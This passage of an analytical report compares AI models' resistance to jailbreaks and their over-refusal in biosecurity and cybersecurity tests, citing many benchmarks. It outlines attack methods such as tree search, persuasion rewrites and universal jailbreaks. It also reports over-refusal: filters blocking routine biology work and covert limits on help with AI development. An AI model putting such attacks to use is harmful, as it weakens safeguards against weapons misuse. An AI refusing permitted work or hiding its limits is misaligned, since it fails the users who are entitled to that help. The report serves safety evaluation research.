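| Success rate, Cisco's single-turn attacks | 18.10% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 2.74% (GPT-5.4) | 6.6 |
| Universal jailbreaks, FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks | 18 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | at least 6 |
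| Universal jailbreaks, FAR.AI's 500 expert-chosen attacks | 231 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | at least 77 |

OpenAI's model does better in every row, and Anthropic's flagship models also beat Google's and SpaceXAI's in all these tests. Neither grader error nor Cisco's commercial interest can easily explain such a consistent split. Grok's ranking against Gemini is less stable, since it depended on Grok's settings in Cisco's tests.

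The size of the gap is much less consistent. Attacks succeed roughly two to seven times as often on Google's models as on OpenAI's. The gap reaches about a hundredfold only in the search for a universal jailbreak, where a high threshold excludes attacks that often fail. The smaller ratios are the better guide for someone who wants a single harmful answer. The larger gap is relevant to someone who needs hundreds of answers for a weapon or a cyberattack, because they depend much more on finding a reusable attack.

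## What strong safeguards cost

FAR.AI argues that any developer could close the gap with known defences at a reasonable cost, which would make weak safeguards a choice. The opposing view is that some developers are unable or unwilling to adopt strong safeguards, because these block useful work, need extra computing power and take a long time to refine. Anthropic's published figures suggest that computing power is now a minor expense. Development time and blocked scientific work are more serious drawbacks.

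### Refusals and computing power

Anthropic's prototype classifiers would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of allowed content, adjusted the thresholds and trained on more varied examples. The improved version refused about 1.74%, and attacks written for the prototype succeeded less often against it. Nobody had designed attacks for the new version, so the comparison is biased in its favor.

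A version covering only chemical weapons increased the computing power needed to run Claude by 23.7%. It also raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic said this increase was not statistically significant, but it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

The 2026 versions cost much less to run. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

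| Design | Computing power, relative to the first design | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

All three later designs were also more robust than the first without refusing more traffic, so the extra robustness here came from better engineering.

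Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final design adds roughly 1% to computation. The design refuses only about one query in 2,000 (0.05%). The paper describes this as an 87% drop, but the older rate of 0.38% came from a different system and a different sample of traffic. Compared with the first design in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

Scientists are a small share of users, so an average over all traffic is a poor measure of how much safeguards hinder them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

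### A year of testing and repair

When FAR.AI ran its final tests in July 2026, Anthropic had been running its new classifiers for about 14 months and OpenAI its layered monitoring for about 12. Anthropic paid outside attackers $95,000 during the prototype's bounty programme and $55,000 after the public challenge. Staff time and computing probably cost far more, since OpenAI alone used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks.

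Developers that start later should need less time, since the Minimal Standard that Timm and colleagues propose requires only publicly described defences. But a published design does not include the trained classifiers or the record of failed and successful attacks that made them effective. Ready-made classifiers may not be adequate either. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* criticises Mistral for releasing a safety classifier without disclosing how it performs on major biosecurity tasks.

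### Measuring refusals in both directions

A low refusal rate is only good if the model refuses the right requests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the BioTIER benchmark to test this in biology. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe its 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand. The prompts fall into three tiers:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers the narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as evading the checks on orders of synthetic DNA. Models should refuse these.
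- **Biomedical dual-use research** (149 prompts) covers topics such as general methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse the public but answer verified researchers.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, including well-known facts about dangerous subjects. Models should always answer.

SecureBio gave each model two scores, the share of prompts it refused in the first two tiers and the share it answered in the third. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. SecureBio sent each prompt ten times, without a jailbreak. It counted a block by the developer's API as a refusal, and three AI judges voted on whether each remaining reply contained the specific information requested. They did not check whether that information was accurate.

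Across 52 models, the refusal score ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Anthropic's strictest models were the main exceptions, with Sonnet 4.6 answering 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answering 78.7%. Most of the harmless questions they refused were close to a dangerous subject. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

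The four strictest models refused harmless questions near the boundary, yet they answered up to 83% of the prompts on one theme that SecureBio considers among the most dangerous. That theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts they answered.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) also argue in *RefusalBench* that a model's overall refusal rate is a poor basis for ranking. Their benchmark groups biology prompts in threes, with the same task framing but different levels of risk: benign, borderline and dual-use. This helps show whether a model is reacting to the risk or just to the kind of task.

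Developers may also doubt that strict refusals achieve much while other models rarely refuse. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that even the best safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. It estimates that those models are only about four months behind closed ones. But that gap can matter when the newest models are the first to give serious help with a dangerous task.

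### Why Claude Opus 5.5 began answering more questions

SecureBio has tested some models repeatedly, and the two scores often move separately:

| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | 98–100%, little change |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | 98–100%, little change |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | 95–98%, little change |
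| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | 86–89%, little change |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5% to about 80% | 97–99%, slight rise |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October to November | about 99%, little change | 37.3% to 56.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5's score on harmless prompts rose between 29 October and 5 November. SecureBio traced the rise to fewer blocks by Anthropic's API, so Anthropic had probably loosened its filters rather than changed the model. Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to Claude Fable 5.1's, and on 9 November it reported that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false alarms since releasing Fable 5.1.

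The change let Opus 5.5 answer about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts while still refusing nearly every hazardous one. So the October filters' extra refusals had added almost no protection against plainly worded requests. They may have added some protection against jailbreaks, which Anthropic's safety margin is partly meant to provide, but BioTIER can't show whether they did.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is better evidence for FAR.AI's view. In May, all of its refusals came from the model itself, but by July nearly all came from blocks by Google's API. Google had evidently added or tightened a filter on a model already in use. Refusals of hazardous prompts rose by 28 points, while refusals of harmless ones barely rose. The dates don't show how long Google had spent building the filter.

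### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

To make over-refusal less of a problem for users, Anthropic has Claude Opus 4.8 answer when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. On average, Opus 4.8 stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions.

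For biologists it happened far more often, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The company no longer thought blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough. The underlying model, for example, had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. As models become more useful to biologists, the overlap between useful and dangerous abilities grows, and blocking biology requests deprives biologists of more help.

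Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion (a misfolded, infectious protein) is without switching to a weaker model. Biologists were frustrated even before Fable 5. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware as saying in May 2026 that using frontier AI for bioengineering was a daily frustration.

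Boyle also helped create a benchmark that supports this complaint. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduced BioSecBench-Refusal, which gives AI agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a biological hazard. LatchBio reports that the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The test is hard because the hazards are hidden, but the result suggests that some safeguards react more to biological vocabulary than to a task's danger.

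Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, fell by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with health questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

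Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a classifier trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses after a block, and they can edit the message and try again or choose a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automatic switching also applies to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 across Claude's apps. SecureBio counts a block as a refusal whatever happens next, so a BioTIER score of 57% understates how many harmless questions get some answer in those apps.

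Users also care whether a company discloses these limits. At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, without telling users when the limits applied. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible, though Willison (2026) argued that it should drop them.

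### Access for verified researchers

Trusted access lifts some blocks for vetted users, which helps the people whom strict filters hinder most. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic gave selected security organisations a version without the cyber safeguards. It planned a similar programme for a small number of biologists, which would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Its later Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals several Claude models with looser biology filters.

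BioTIER's middle tier depends on such schemes. Work on a live vaccine, for instance, requires scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The text of a request often doesn't show whether the person asking is a vaccine researcher, so a filter that checks only the text has to block some researchers or let some attackers through.

Verification has its own weaknesses. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a threat report in which Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic concluded that safeguarding dual-use biology will require "account and institutional signals" to verify users. But the same report linked significant dual-use research to state actors who routinely evade Anthropic's access controls. A state laboratory may also have better credentials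 than an honest researcher at a small company. And trusted access can't restrict open-weight models, because people can use them without an account.

### Robust models that refuse little

If developers could buy robustness only by refusing more, the models that are hardest to jailbreak would also refuse the most harmless requests. Seven models appear in both BioTIER and the earlier test that rewrote harmful requests in literary styles. The last column gives the success rate of the rewritten requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

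| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Success rate of rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 86–89% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 98–100% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3% | 98–100% | 88.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.1% | 98–100% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (May) | 45.5% | 98–100% | 61.4% |

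The two Claude models were the most robust and refused the most harmless prompts, so over-refusal may have contributed to their attack success rates of zero. The other five models answered nearly all the harmless prompts, yet attack success rates on them still ranged from 24% to 89%. Grok 4.20 refused more of the plain hazardous prompts than GPT-5.4, but the rewritten requests worked on it more than three times as often.

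A model can also resist jailbreaks without being especially strict. On 2 July 2026, GPT-5.5 refused only 52.3% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones. FAR.AI tested it the same week and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. OpenAI seems to block a narrower range of biology requests than SecureBio recommends, but to defend that range well. FAR.AI's attacks were static, so Claude's wider margin of refusals might still give it an advantage against an attacker who adapts.

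Developers seem to benefit most from accepting over-refusal when it lets them release a model sooner. Anthropic says that without Fable 5's broad biology filter, it would have had to delay the model's general release by weeks or months while it built a more precise one. It chose to release the model sooner, and biologists bore much of the burden of the filter's unnecessary refusals.

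## Comparisons that change one factor at a time

Claude and Grok differ in their training, their filters and their developers' priorities, so the gap between them can't show which of these matters most. Comparisons that change only one factor are better evidence, but most of the available ones change something else as well, because outsiders can't retrain a company's model or switch off its filters, and developers rarely publish results for each layer of safeguards.

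### Large and small models from one company

Davies recalls that when he entered the field, people thought models might become hard to jailbreak simply by getting smarter, because a smart enough model would understand what the attacker was doing and refuse.

UK AISI tested whether more capable models resist jailbreaks better, using attacks that people had devised in a public contest it ran with Gray Swan. It compared each model's resistance to those attacks with the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but the R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

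The attacks came from the same contest, but the models came from different companies with different training and filters. Those differences could hide a real effect of capability. GPQA is also a crude measure, and Davies calls it flawed.

Models from a single company make a fairer comparison, since the company probably trains and protects them in similar ways. Conley and Chang tested several sizes of model from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are the success rates of their multi-turn attacks:

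| Developer | Flagship | Smaller model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 24.68% | GPT-5.4 Mini: 12.18% | GPT-5.4 Nano: 12.61% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 11.16% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 12.97% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 13.53% |

The developer mattered much more than the size of the model. Even Anthropic's smallest model was far more robust than Google's flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, which was jailbroken 73.35% of the time. OpenAI's flagship was jailbroken about twice as often as the company's smaller models. Anthropic's flagship did slightly better than Anthropic's smaller ones, but with fewer than 100 conversations per model, differences that small could be chance.

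Capability seems to help more against static attacks, according to benchmark research that Conley and Chang cite. This may be because a more capable model recognises stock tricks more easily.

UK AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into them. The weak correlation between capability and safeguard strength is good evidence that capability isn't the main cause. It doesn't prove that effort is, because two companies could spend the same amount on defences of very different quality.

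### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for other subjects

UK AISI's experts also jailbroke one model on different subjects. They needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, a 30-fold difference. The model, its developer and the team attacking it stayed the same.

The cause of this difference must be specific to biology, so it can't be the model's overall ability or its developer's general attitude to safety. Davies credits companies' "dedicated investment" in protecting a small set of subjects. That could include a monitor built only for biology, or training the model to refuse biology requests more firmly than others, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

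Changing the developer made less difference than changing the subject. When the experts attacked recent models from different companies on biological misuse, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, a tenfold difference. These times are rough and cover only a few models, so the two ratios mainly show that both factors matter a great deal.

The difference in subject may also explain part of the 30-fold gap, since biological misuse is easier to block without hindering legitimate users. The developer may also have made little attempt to block some of the other material, in which case the ten minutes would reflect a missing safeguard rather than a weak one.

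FAR.AI's tests suggest that the subjects where a model is most vulnerable don't depend much on whether experts choose the attacks or they are picked at random. Timm and colleagues ranked ten pairings of a model (Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) and a subject by how often attacks succeeded. Random and expert-chosen attacks produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.93. Both sets of attacks used the same building blocks, so some agreement was likely.

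### GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers off

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of one model before its release, each with different safeguards. One was "railfree", a term that SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* uses for a model with no system-level safeguards and no learned refusals.

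SecureBio gave the variants Advanced Screening Evasion, a set of tasks in which an AI agent tries to get around the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. A model with working safeguards should refuse every task.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Off | 0% |
| First variant with classifiers off | Off | 2.1% |
| Revised variant with classifiers off | Off | 100% |
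| Three variants with production safeguards | On | 100% |

All the variants shared an underlying checkpoint, or saved version of the model. They had nearly the same knowledge, scoring between about 59% and 62% on a test of practical virology. The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the screening tasks, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain why the other variants refused them.

The first variant is strong evidence for the filter explanation. Without classifiers, the model refused about one request in 50, while the variants with production safeguards refused every request through system-level blocks. An outsider testing the finished product would have seen every request refused, with no sign that the model itself contributed almost nothing.

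With the classifiers still off, the revised variant refused everything, which is equally strong evidence that filters aren't the only way to get this result. The model could go from refusing almost nothing to refusing everything while its knowledge barely changed. Refusals had also fallen between releases. Earlier checkpoints that SecureBio had tested with classifiers off, such as GPT-6 Astra, refused all these requests, although GPT-6 Astra scored only about three percentage points lower on the virology test.

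The 2.1% figure slightly understates the first variant's caution. In some cases, the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one, then kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but warns that someone could apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

OpenAI repaired the problem quickly. SecureBio got access on 26 October, reported its first findings on 30 October and received updated variants on 6 November, 11 days before OpenAI released the model. This supports FAR.AI's view that a developer can fix a known weakness if it wants to, though a repair prompted by one benchmark may not work for other dangerous tasks.

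SecureBio's figures here measure refusals, not resistance to jailbreaks, which is their main limitation. A model can refuse every plain request and still comply with a disguised one, as the released GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes did in Gray Swan's biological tests. The results also can't show how much the classifiers add to the revised variant, because it already refused everything without them. SecureBio still considers both the model's own refusals and the classifiers important, because an attacker may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

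Google made a similar change to a model already in public use when it added a new or stricter biology filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro between May and July 2026. FAR.AI's random search that summer found no biology jailbreaks, which fits the filter explanation, but proving it would require results from the same test before the change.

### What changed between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

Ten expert-chosen attacks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues found no such improvement in the other four domains, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall. The model and its filters may both have changed, but a safeguard aimed at biology would explain this pattern better than a general improvement in the model.

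The drop from ten to none is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two versions were equally vulnerable and the ten jailbreaks were independent, all ten would occur with Grok 4.3 rather than the other version only about once in 1,000 times. Attacks that share components aren't independent, so the real probability is higher. The 75% threshold also exaggerates the change.

Tests of later versions give mixed evidence on whether the biology safeguard was a filter or a trained refusal. Grok 4.5's API blocked 82% of FAR.AI's plain biology requests, which suggests a filter. But when LatchBio gave Grok 4.6 research tasks that concealed a biological hazard, it found that the refusals came mainly from the model rather than from input classifiers, unlike those of other models it had tested. Grok 4.6 was also the only model to refuse more than half of the hazardous tasks and answer more than half of the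 routine ones, whichever software LatchBio used to run it as an agent.

Filters mattered again that autumn, when Grok 4.7 began refusing fewer hazardous biology prompts. SecureBio traced the fall to a change in how often the API blocked requests. SpaceXAI therefore seems to use both kinds of safeguard in biology, in a mix that varies between versions and over time.

### Where Claude still fails

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with especially cautious filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If those filters are the main reason for its robustness, most successful attacks on it should involve other subjects.

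*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* makes it possible to check this for cybersecurity. The study, first carried out in June 2026 and later extended to Fable 5.1, used two kinds of attack on all three of its Claude models:

- **Tree search:** An attacking AI model writes several prompts, sees how Claude responds, and develops the most promising ones further.
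- **Persuasion:** The attacking model rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without seeing any response.

An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated Claude's answer as harmful. The study's counts give these success rates for cybersecurity and for everything else:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
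|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| All other subjects | 5.4% | 3.0% | 8.9% |

The attack success rate fell by a factor of 33 in cybersecurity from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but by less than half in the other subjects. Cybersecurity, which is filtered, made up about 9% of the attempts on Fable 5 but only four of the 426 successes. In exploit development, a part of cybersecurity, attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model.

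The results for Fable 5.1 make the pattern more convincing. On requests about crime and economic harm, persuasion succeeded 15.7% of the time, up from 0.5% with Fable 5. On cybersecurity requests, the success rate rose only from zero to 1.2%. The cyber classifiers are the obvious candidate to explain why resistance held up better there, but training aimed at cyber requests could have had the same effect.

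The study has no separate category for biology or chemistry, so both remain untested. Its general physical-safety category combines dangerous instructions with subjects such as self-harm, drugs and animal abuse.

Fable 5 also often gave no reply at all, which complicates the comparison:

| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
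| Tree search, success rate among replies | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, success rate among replies | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

When Fable 5 replied, tree search worked on it almost as often as on Opus 4.8, so most of its advantage against that kind of attack came from not replying. Fable 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8 against persuasion even when it replied, which suggests that the models respond differently to persuasive framing.

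A model usually writes a short refusal when it declines a request, so an empty reply may mean that a filter stopped the response. If so, the filters acted well beyond cybersecurity, because even if Fable 5 gave no reply to any of the cyber attempts, it must also have given none to more than a third of the other attempts. Perhaps the filters react to signs of a jailbreak as well as to the subject, or some of the empty replies came from the model itself. The study can't distinguish these possibilities.

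The success rates among replies also don't compare the three models on the same set of attacks, because the prompts that got no reply were probably different from those that got one. These rates also leave out failed attacks, since an attacker who gets no reply has failed, whatever the reason.

The attacking model also changed between the two rounds of testing. The one used on Fable 5.1 was newer than the one used on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a better attacker could make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is. That can't be the whole explanation, because tree search became about half as successful on requests about child safety. Fable 5 was also the most robust of the three models no matter how many judges had to agree, while the order of the other two depended on that number.

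The study states that it didn't model production safeguards such as output filters. But its tests ran on models accessed through a hosted service, so Anthropic's classifiers probably affected the results.

### Turning reasoning on

Cisco ran the same evaluation on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off and then on. The success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% for multi-turn attacks and from 34.15% to 23.98% for single-message attacks.

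Conley and Chang call this the cleanest comparison between related models in their study, because only one setting changed on the same model. A drop this large is very unlikely to be chance, even with about 97 conversations per setting. The drop supports the explanation that a model's own behaviour matters, and shows that a developer or customer can change robustness without retraining the model.

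The two versions could still differ in more than reasoning, because SpaceXAI controls what the setting changes. The attackers also adapted to each response, so the conversations diverged after the first message. And if SpaceXAI uses a filter that monitors the model's reasoning, turning reasoning on would give the filter more text to check, so part of the improvement could come from the filter.

Other evidence, including SpaceXAI's tests of Grok 4.1 and the experiments by Ri and colleagues, suggests that reasoning doesn't always help this much. LatchBio found that GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of tasks with a concealed biological hazard when they could reason, compared with 13% when they received the tasks directly. LatchBio considers these figures preliminary because API blocks left few of the models' own decisions to study.

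Turning reasoning on closed a little over half of the gap between Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 in Cisco's multi-turn tests, but Grok 4.1 Fast was still the third most vulnerable of the 15 models. A low reasoning setting also can't explain Grok 4.5's poor result on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because FAR.AI tested that model at its highest reasoning level.

### Blocks by the provider and refusals by the model

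When a company's API blocks a request, a tester can record that the refusal came from outside the model. Counting these blocks seems like an easy way to measure how much filters contribute. Artificial Analysis, which launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026, considers how models refused as well as how often.

The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. Its first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is more a matter of judgement.

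The company leaves out classifiers only when it tests open-weight models, so the index can't separate the effect of public weights from the effect of classifiers. Running the same open-weight model with and without a classifier would help separate the two.

For closed models, a count of blocks shows which safeguard acted first, but not what would have happened without it. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with production safeguards on, system-level blocks accounted for all the refusals. Without the classifiers, one variant of the model would have refused almost nothing and another would have refused everything, but a tester who saw only the blocks couldn't have told which variant was behind them.

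LatchBio also notes that when an API blocks a request, outsiders can't tell whether an input classifier, an output classifier or a probe blocked it. To study one layer on its own, LatchBio gave 33 hazardous problems and 40 routine research tasks directly to input classifiers, with no chatbot behind them. It concluded that open-source classifiers don't stop AI from helping with biological weapons. So having a filter doesn't by itself make a model robust.

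Running the same jailbreaks against each of the GPT-6.2 Astra variants that OpenAI gave SecureBio would be a more direct test in biology. If other developers gave testers the same access, testers could use FAR.AI's attacks to measure how much of the gap between Claude and Grok comes from the models and how much from the filters around them.
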